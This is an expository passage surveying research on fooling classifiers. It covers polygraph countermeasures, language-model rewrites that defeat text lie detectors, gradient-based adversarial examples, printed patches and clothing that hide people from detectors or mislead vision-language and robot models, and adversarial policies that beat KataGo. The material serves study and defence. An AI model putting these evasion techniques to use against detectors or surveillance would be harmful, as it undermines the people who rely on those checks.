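To calculate the best classifier, a designer needs to know the costs of gaming it. With arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal classifier can be computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, where, roughly, each state has a price that doesn't depend on how a person reached it. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 books. Hardt and colleagues tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their cost estimates were wrong.

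### Paying people to fool a phone app

Simulated gaming does not show whether real people behave as the model assumes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated "digital credit" apps, which decide whether to lend to people by analysing how they use their phones. An estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from such an app at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people for resembling a particular type of person, such as a high earner.

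The researchers first recorded ordinary phone use and compared it with participants' survey answers about themselves. They then measured what each behaviour costs to fake. Each week the app offered each participant a randomly chosen challenge, such as earning 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent in the evening. Some weeks carried no incentive, for comparison. In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants were told only about this offer. Others also received the formula used to classify them, with sliders that showed what they would earn by changing each behaviour.

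In the model, changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a user ½kd² cents, where k is higher for behaviours that are harder to fake. If the app pays b cents per action, the user does best by adding b/k actions a week. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate k at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so paying one cent per action should produce about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra calls. Calls received are harder still to fake, with a k of 1.11, presumably because someone else has to make them.

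A standard method weights each behaviour by how well that behaviour predicts income in ordinary phone use. The "strategy-robust" method also predicts how much people will change each behaviour once they are paid for it, and picks the weights that will be most accurate after those changes. Both methods rewarded outgoing calls at a similar rate, 0.63 and 0.54 cents each. High earners send fewer texts, so the standard method deducted 0.40 cents per text. The robust method cut this to 0.11 cents and put some weight on evening texts instead.

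Across three targets (income, intelligence and general phone activity), the standard rule's typical error was $4.00 when participants didn't know the formula and $4.93 when they did. The robust rule's typical error was $4.31 when they knew the formula. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that disclosure made the standard rule 23% worse and the robust rule 9.3% worse. The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the size of the robust rule's advantage is uncertain.

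This is good evidence that measuring the cost of faking helps, but weaker evidence about how well such rules would work for a lender. Even before anyone gamed the rules, a dozen phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, compared with 76% of the variation in phone activity. The behaviours therefore carried little information about income that gaming could remove. The comparison of disclosed income rules also rests on only 91 weekly results for the standard rule and 74 for the robust one.

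Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts. Both changes were in the wrong direction, though the estimates are too noisy to rule out no change at all. Secrecy probably gave the standard rule some protection. But Hardt and colleagues regard secrecy as a poor long-term defence, because the details may leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules from its decisions, as the Oslo traders did with Timber Hill's program.

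Companies that rely on secrecy usually retrain their models when people catch on. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with a case chosen to show how standard methods can fail. When people began to game an ordinary rule, its squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961, while a rule designed to be robust to gaming had an error of 1.94. Retraining the ordinary rule on all the data so far took about a thousand rounds to bring its error close to the robust rule's. Retraining it only on the latest round never settled, because the rule kept alternating between high and low weights on the cue that was easiest to fake.

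Few organisations could run a 1,557-person experiment before setting a rule, so the researchers suggest asking experts instead. They asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the challenges. The respondents underestimated the costs of faking, but the costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones, which might be enough for a designer to identify which cues to distrust.

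### How to beat a polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and heart rate while an examiner asks questions. No particular reading means someone is lying, because an honest person accused of theft may be as frightened as the thief. The comparison-question test tries to solve this by comparing each person's reactions to two kinds of question. The examiner asks relevant questions, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?", and comparison questions, such as "Have you ever taken something that didn't belong to you?" The examiner presents the comparison questions so that nearly everyone will answer no and feel uneasy about it.

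According to the theory behind the test, an innocent person worries more about the comparison questions, and a guilty person worries more about the relevant questions, which are the ones about the safe. In one common scoring system, the examiner scores each pair of reactions from −3 (much stronger to the relevant question) to +3 (much stronger to the comparison question). A total of +6 or more is a pass, −6 or less is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive.

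Because the score depends on a difference, a liar who can't stay calm about the safe can make himself react more strongly to the comparison questions. Honts, Raskin and Kircher tested this in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (1994). Volunteers committed a mock crime and then got at most half an hour of training in biting their tongues, pressing their toes against the floor or counting backwards by sevens during the comparison questions. About half of them beat the test, and the examiners had difficulty spotting what they were doing.

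So these reactions are not an index in Spence's sense, because a person can alter them, with an effort that is trivial compared with a prison sentence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, calls such countermeasures a potentially serious threat, but adds that nobody knew whether they would fool an examiner trained to look for them. It also found no research on whether innocent people could use them to improve their chances of passing. That matters because honest people can fail for reasons they don't control. The review cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in the way examiners expect of liars.

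### Ten spies among ten thousand

The polygraph works better than chance on people without training in countermeasures. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test. The index can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truth-teller. The Council expected the polygraph to be less accurate in real investigations, since most of the studies were of low quality and used mock crimes with little at stake.

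The Council then worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using a test with an accuracy of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve. If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, so only about 0.5% of those who failed would be spies. If they set the threshold to protect loyal employees, only 39 of those would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The test would then classify about 99.5% of employees correctly, compared with 99.9% if the agency tested nobody and trusted everyone.

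The outcome is very different when half the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case. The National Research Council calculated that 83% to 98% of those who failed would then be guilty, depending on the threshold. A police force's good experience with the polygraph therefore doesn't justify using it to screen staff.

Countermeasures worsen the screening results because they help spies pass without reducing the number of false alarms. If half of the eight spies beat the test as the volunteers in the 1994 experiment did, the agency would have four spies among 1,602 suspects.

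The Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees at federal agencies. It accepted that testing might still deter spies or prompt confessions. Those benefits come from people believing that the machine works, and the Council warned that officials who believe it too may relax other precautions.

### Faces at the border

Software that reads emotions from faces relies on cues that are even easier to fake, since anyone can smile. It also misreads people who aren't faking. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and whether they make it only then. Angry adults scowled about 30% of the time, more often than chance would predict, but people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. A program that detected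 every scowl would still miss most anger and would often report anger where there was none.

The European Union nevertheless paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and included software meant to detect lies at borders. Before a journey, a traveller would sit in front of a webcam and answer an animated border guard's questions about things like the contents of a suitcase. The software analysed small movements of the face and produced a risk score for the human guards. In an early test on 32 people, some of whom were told to lie, it was right about 75% of the time. The sample was very small, and volunteers who lie on instruction have little reason to practise.

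The project ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but the EU never put the system into regular service. In 2019 a journalist for *The Intercept* tried it at the border between Serbia and Hungary and answered all 16 questions truthfully. The system classed four of her answers as lies and recommended further checks. One false alarm can't establish an error rate, but if the claimed 75% accuracy held for honest travellers, the software would wrongly flag about 2,500 of every 10,000.

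### Whether machines detect lies better than people

People are also poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of studies involving 24,483 judges, who had no special aids and usually saw or heard strangers briefly. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classed 61% of truths and 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

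A machine therefore doesn't need to be very accurate to detect lies better than people. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues trained a language model on true and invented written statements about people's weekend plans. It classified about 67% of new statements correctly, while human readers did no better than chance. The comparison is only partly fair, because the model had been trained on many examples of this kind of statement and the readers had not.

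Training a model to detect one kind of lie doesn't seem to help it much with other kinds. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained a model on statements about opinions, memories and plans. It was right about 79% of the time when its training had included all three types. When they trained it on two types and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell to near chance. It had probably learned more about how people lie in a particular exercise than about how they lie in general.

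General-purpose language models need no such training, but early results were unimpressive. Markowitz and Levine ran 12 experiments in which models judged whether people were lying (*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, 2025). In one set of short interrogations, the models caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that is about 53% accuracy, slightly below that of Bond and DePaulo's human judges. A model that calls most people liars would be useless for screening, where almost everyone is honest. Newer models may do better, and these results don't measure how well models judge their opponents in games and negotiations.

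Unlike these tests, *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) let the liar prepare for the machine. The researchers had a language model rewrite 262 invented autobiographical stories to sound true. When the model tailored its rewriting to the machine detectors, their accuracy fell to 51%, about chance. Without that tailoring, they were right 63% to 78% of the time. Human judges also fell to chance when the rewriting was tailored to them.

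That experiment is probably the best guide to how well automated lie detection from text would work in practice. Rewriting a story takes seconds and little effort, so by Spence's reasoning a machine can learn little from the wording once liars know it is reading. Checking what the story claims is more promising, because a liar can polish a sentence about being in Oslo on Tuesday much more easily than he can produce a hotel record for that night.

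### What European law allows

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover software that analyses only the wording of an email. It is less clear whether judging that someone is lying counts as inferring an emotion.

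Police and border authorities may use AI lie detectors where other EU or national law permits them. The EU AI Act classes AI systems that they use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk, along with emotion recognition that it doesn't ban. The Act doesn't cover a traditional polygraph scored by hand, because that isn't an AI system. The obligations for these high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

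From then on, providers will have to document how accurate their systems are and arrange for human oversight. The Act also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. Its drafters mainly had cyberattacks in mind, and it doesn't specify whether a border lie detector must withstand deception by a traveller who has practised in front of a webcam.

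## Disguises and decoys against trained detectors

A computer can find pictures that fool object-recognition software by using the same calculation that trains the software, whereas a traveller who wants to beat a lie detector at the border has to practise.

An image classifier turns the brightness values of a picture's pixels into a score for each label it can give, such as "cat" or "lorry". Programmers train it on pictures that people have labelled instead of writing its rules themselves. Its weights, the numbers that determine how pixels affect scores, start at random values. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

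A person detector also has to work out where people are. YOLOv2, a popular detector from 2016, divides a picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box gets one score for whether it contains an object and others for what the object is. The system reports a person if the scores pass a threshold that its operator chooses.

### Stars, moons and walking Marines

Training favours any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not a person would use it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the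 positions of the stars and moons rather than their shapes.

In shortcut learning, a detector learns a rule that works on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. Standard tests don't reveal the shortcut because testers usually draw the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, where the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers. A bigger collection with the same bias would not reveal it either.

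Something similar probably happened to the Squad X sensor. In its training data, an upright outline moving at walking pace would have predicted "person" as well as any other feature, and testing it on more walking Marines would not have revealed the problem. This explains why the somersaults worked better than it explains why the cardboard box did, since the box would have hidden most of the person even from a detector that used no shortcuts.

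### Many tiny changes

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the picture to raise it. If he changes each pixel i by a small amount δᵢ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at that pixel. Suppose he allows no pixel to change by more than ε. The sum is then largest when every pixel changes by the full ε, in the direction of its gradient's sign:

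x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, L is the loss for the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss with respect to all the pixels. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published this method in 2014. The altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if the model misjudges it and a person would not.

A linear classifier shows how the changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is above zero. A picture of a Marine scores 0.5. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, or 1% of its range, and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a person. Random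 noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of its effects cancel out.

Deep networks aren't linear, so one step in the direction of the gradient may not be enough. Attackers usually take several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and bringing any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. This requires access to the weights, but an attacker without them can often use another model as a stand-in, because changes designed to fool one network often fool others trained independently.

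### Printed patches

Few attackers can edit a surveillance camera's footage, but they can carry something in front of the camera. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a square patch, about 40 cm across, to hide a person from YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch onto each person it found, and adjusted the patch's pixels to lower the detector's confidence that any object was there. To prepare the patch for real-world use, they randomly rotated, resized and dimmed it while adjusting it, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

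With the patch added to test photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found without it. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%. Another version of the patch, designed to lower the "person" score as well, came to look like a teddy bear. The detector reported a teddy bear, a deception Bell and Whaley would call repackaging.

These percentages come from patches pasted in by computer. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch. They reported that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch didn't work well against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

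### Clothes that hide the wearer

A T-shirt is more convenient than a board, but its wrinkles distort the printed pattern. For *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues filmed people walking in shirts with a checkerboard print to learn how the fabric moves, then designed a pattern that would still work as it moved. The printed shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%. A shirt printed with a patch made by Thys and colleagues' method hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

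The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the side. Its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly. Sitting down also made it less effective, because the pose covered part of the pattern. The attacker also needed to know which detector was in use. In digital tests, a pattern designed for one of the two detectors fooled the other in only 10 to 13% of frames.

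Later designs overcame some of these limits. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports an average success rate of 93% outdoors at 3 metres, over angles up to 30 degrees. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), a pattern on shirts, skirts and dresses hid the wearer almost every time from directly in front or behind. It also worked better than the rival designs at nearly every angle in between.

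Clothes that fool person detectors can look ordinary. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) describes patterns that resemble everyday camouflage. They evaded Faster R-CNN in 86% of tests, and the success rate stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres. Clothes with a random camouflage pattern never worked. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% at most angles around the full circle, and again ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. These tests don't show that camouflage is useless against machines in a wood, because armies designed it to hide soldiers from human eyes, usually at much greater distances and against matching backgrounds.

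The rising percentages are only a rough measure of progress, because the tests used different detectors, thresholds and distances. Most of the distances were short, and the designers had plenty of access to the detectors they were attacking. An intruder who doesn't know what software a camera uses would probably do worse.

### Decoys

A decoy presents a false target rather than hiding a real one, as clothing does. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks, after Russian drones spotted the replicas and passed on their positions. The officials had an interest in advertising the success. Nothing in their account suggests that software identified the targets, so it is better evidence of how decoys work against people than against trained detectors. Decoys are still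 attractive because a wooden launcher costs far less than a cruise missile.

A decoy aimed only at a machine may not need to look like anything to a person. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes adjusting the pixels of random noise until a network was over 90% confident that it was, say, a cat. The result still looked like noise to a person. Networks can also report absent objects without an attacker. Geirhos and colleagues mention one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

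A printed decoy would have to keep working as the light and viewing angle change, as the clothes do, and a military decoy may also need to give off heat or reflect radar. The clothing experiments measured only whether the detector missed a person, so they don't show how often a printed decoy would cause a false alarm.

### Why detectors are so easy to fool

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. To test this, they took photographs of, for example, dogs, altered them slightly until a trained network classified them as cats, and labelled them "cat". Every label in the new collection looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on only these images. It classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy,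 so the faint patterns must carry real information about cats.

This is strong evidence that such patterns exist and that networks use them. The patterns also explain why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same ones. But Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that the patterns explain every adversarial example, and they cite another researcher who constructed some that don't use them. The patterns may also be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people did much better than chance at guessing the labels that machines had given to adversarial images.

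Another explanation is a lack of data. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed, in a simple mathematical model, that learning to classify robustly can take far more examples than learning to classify accurately. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained real networks to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, which they supplemented with up to 300 million artificial pictures. The extra data raised accuracy under attack, but they project that accuracy would level off at about 90%. Even getting close to that with the methods of 2024 would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

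The geometrical explanation treats a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the pictures an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat" spread across about 3,060 of those dimensions, while natural photographs of cats spread across at most about 20. If the network's "cat" region extends across nearly all the dimensions, a picture of anything else must lie close to it, and a small change will move the picture into that region.

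In a test of 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that large regions cause the weakness. The comparison with people is also a little uneven, because people accept drawings and grainy pictures of cats as well as natural photographs. Human vision copes with most of these changes, so the geometry doesn't make such errors unavoidable for every observer.

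*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store more features than they have room for, which makes the features overlap. An attacker can then shift the feature he cares about by disturbing many unrelated ones. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can be vulnerable without it.

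These accounts are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects two of them using artificial data in which the researchers knew in advance which features were fragile. Training the network against attacks made it drop exactly those features, which left fewer to overlap.

### Training against attacks, and what it costs

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers to the attacks. As a formula, they look for the weights θ that achieve

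min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ to a picture x, with correct label y, that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep that maximum loss low. Researchers usually approximate the inner maximum with about ten of the small gradient steps described earlier. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

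If Ilyas and colleagues are right, this must also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the model gives up patterns that help classify them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss for 186 models from RobustBench, the main public ranking of hardened image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object, the hardened models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design.

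The table gives Bunzel's figures for the most robust model in each of three rankings. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods, and pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Test | Maximum change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
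| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network tested by Salvatore and colleagues classified 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under attack. Adversarial training is a large improvement, but progress seems to have slowed. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 71% to 74% in 2024, and Bunzel's survey of July 2026 found no model in the rankings newer than 2024. These scores are upper limits, because someone may yet find a stronger attack.

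A good score also doesn't cover a patch or a patterned coat, which changes some pixels a great deal. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested Faster R-CNN with various defences, including adversarial training, on footage of a person turning in circles. One outfit got past several of the defences. Two defences that search the picture for suspiciously complex regions worked better as the person came closer.

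### How people compare

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly classify about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 74% for their best network. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the network and got about 64% of them right. The 90% figure assumes that they would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371. The attack also targeted the network's weaknesses rather than people's, which made the test easier for people.

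The researchers judged that the attack had spoiled 727 of the pictures, either by making the object unrecognisable or by making it look like something else. Without those, the network scored 79% and the human estimate rose to 96%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model of the time, got 44% of the 2,629 pictures right. Pictures designed to fool a small classifier were therefore also harder for GPT-4 than for people.

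Making a model harder to fool doesn't necessarily make it see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two hardened models disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the models' answers. Each of the four models involved matched individual people's choices about 50% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched them about 86% of the time. The models' average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two models that disagreed. A fairer test used 17 hardened models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

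### Models that describe what they see

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures and learn from far more varied data than person detectors do, but patches can still fool them. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a patch cut the accuracy of one such model, BLIP-2, from 66% to 47% on questions about infrared pictures. The wrong answers were still fluent, but often misstated who was in the picture or what they were doing.

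The consequences can be worse when a model controls a robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In simulation, a patch designed on a different but related model cut its success rate on set tasks from 98% to 6%. The paper also reports strong effects in physical tests.

One likely reason is that many of these systems process images with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP's categories are as oversized as an ordinary classifier's. Even the region for a meaningless string of letters filled most of the space of possible images.

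Researchers have only begun to compare older detectors directly with these models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) sets out a common test that uses a patch designed against each model, but the patches are digital. BLIP-2 is also small and dates from 2023, so its results are a poor guide to how the largest models of 2026 would respond to a printed patch.

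### Defences outside the model

A second kind of sensor helps if a disguise that fools one doesn't fool the other. Suppose a printed coat fools a colour camera 90% of the time and a thermal camera 10% of the time. If the two fail independently and either can raise the alarm, the coat fools both only 9% of the time. However, there are more false alarms, since each camera adds its own.

An attacker can fool a detector that combines visible-light and thermal cameras by designing a disguise for both. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that worked against several ways of combining the two images, from all sides and at distances from 2.5 to 20 metres. The second camera still makes the disguise harder to produce, because the attacker has to control how the clothes look in both images.

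Tracking a person over time should help against disguises that work only intermittently. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt evaded YOLOv2 in 57% of frames. If frames were independent, it would evade detection in ten consecutive frames only 0.4% of the time, while clothes that work in 90% of frames would do so 35% of the time. But frames aren't independent, because someone facing the camera at a good angle in one frame is probably still doing so in the next. Tracking therefore helps most when the wearer has to turn or walk a long way.

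In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested attacks on camera systems for self-driving cars. An attack on the detector had to succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect the tracking. But they could nearly always mislead the tracker about where an object was heading by making the object appear slightly out of place for about three frames.

Human confirmation of alerts is most useful against decoys that exploit a machine's peculiarities. A guard who sees a sheet of coloured noise will dismiss the alert, though a good wooden rocket launcher may fool him too. Confirmation helps much less against disguises, because a guard who looks only at alerts will never see the person the detector missed. To catch that person, someone has to watch some of the footage that raised no alert.

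## Trained game players and the opponents trained to beat them

An opponent in a game can respond to each of the machine's moves, whereas a pattern printed on a coat stays the same whatever the detector does. The opponent can also spend a hundred moves setting up a single blunder by the machine. But he can change what the machine observes only by making legal moves, while someone attacking an image classifier can often edit its input directly.

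Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. It starts with roughly random moves and adjusts its weights to make moves that led to wins more likely. The result is a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Self-play has left some large weaknesses in these programs, even though an opponent that improves as fast as the program ought to find and exploit them.

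### How much a policy can lose

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy μ is

v* − min over ν of V(μ, ν)

V(μ, ν) is the average result for a player who uses μ against an opponent who uses ν. The value of the game, v*, is the average result the player can guarantee by playing perfectly.

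In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, so his exploitability is 1. If he chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so his exploitability is ¼. Choosing each a third of the time reduces it to 0. Yet all three policies break even against an opponent who chooses at random, so a long run of games against such opponents would not distinguish them.

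Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to check every opposing policy. But any known opponent sets a minimum for a program's exploitability. If the players alternate going first, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so an attacker that wins 97% of games shows that its victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

### Losing to an opponent on the floor

An adversarial policy is a strategy, using only permitted moves, that an attacker trains to make one particular opponent blunder. The attacker freezes this opponent, called the victim, so that it stops learning. He then trains a new player against it by trial and error, with a reward for winning. Since the victim no longer changes, it is effectively part of the new player's surroundings, and the two-player game becomes a learning problem for one. Freezing is realistic because companies often test a model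 and then stop training it before they release it.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a two-legged runner had to get past a blocker and cross a line. The attacker could watch what the runner did but had no access to its weights. Training a new blocker took about eight hours on four processor cores and less than 3% of the practice the runner had received.

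The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, without the two touching. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed one, taken from a typical starting pose, so that the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
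|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Being able to see the blocker helped the runner against an ordinary opponent but made it do much worse against the adversarial one. This is strong evidence that the adversarial blocker won through what the runner observed, since the blocker's body was in the same place whether or not the runner could see it. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so a strange pose wasn't enough. It had to be one that training had selected.

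The attack worked less well where the rules limited it. In a sumo game, a player that fell over lost at once, so the adversarial player learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling player, but against two other victims the kneeling player won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots were harder to beat this way than two-legged ones. Gleave and colleagues suspected that this was because a four-legged victim received only 15 numbers describing its opponent's body, instead of 24. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller input was the cause.

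Training the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against an ordinary blocker unless it was trained against both. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the original had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so they may have lost because they were poor players. To test that, researchers needed to attack a system that played far better than any person.

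### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones don't move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points normally can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

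KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. For each position, its neural network estimates who will win and gives a probability for each next move. A search then tries promising moves and replies before the program chooses. KataGo's developers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

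In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) kept that version of KataGo fixed and trained attackers against it. An untrained attacker would lose every game and learn little, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run KataGo on any position, but not access to its weights.

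Their first attacker beat KataGo by getting it to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's stones still stood in its territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the rules KataGo was using, it lost the territory and the game because the stones were still there. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

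They repeated the attack on the patched program, and this time the attacker found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The attacker first builds a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a connected ring of its own. The attacker then places stones around the outside, so that the ring is caught between two enemy groups and starts to run out of liberties. A human amateur would see the danger and rescue the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to decide the game.

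This cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

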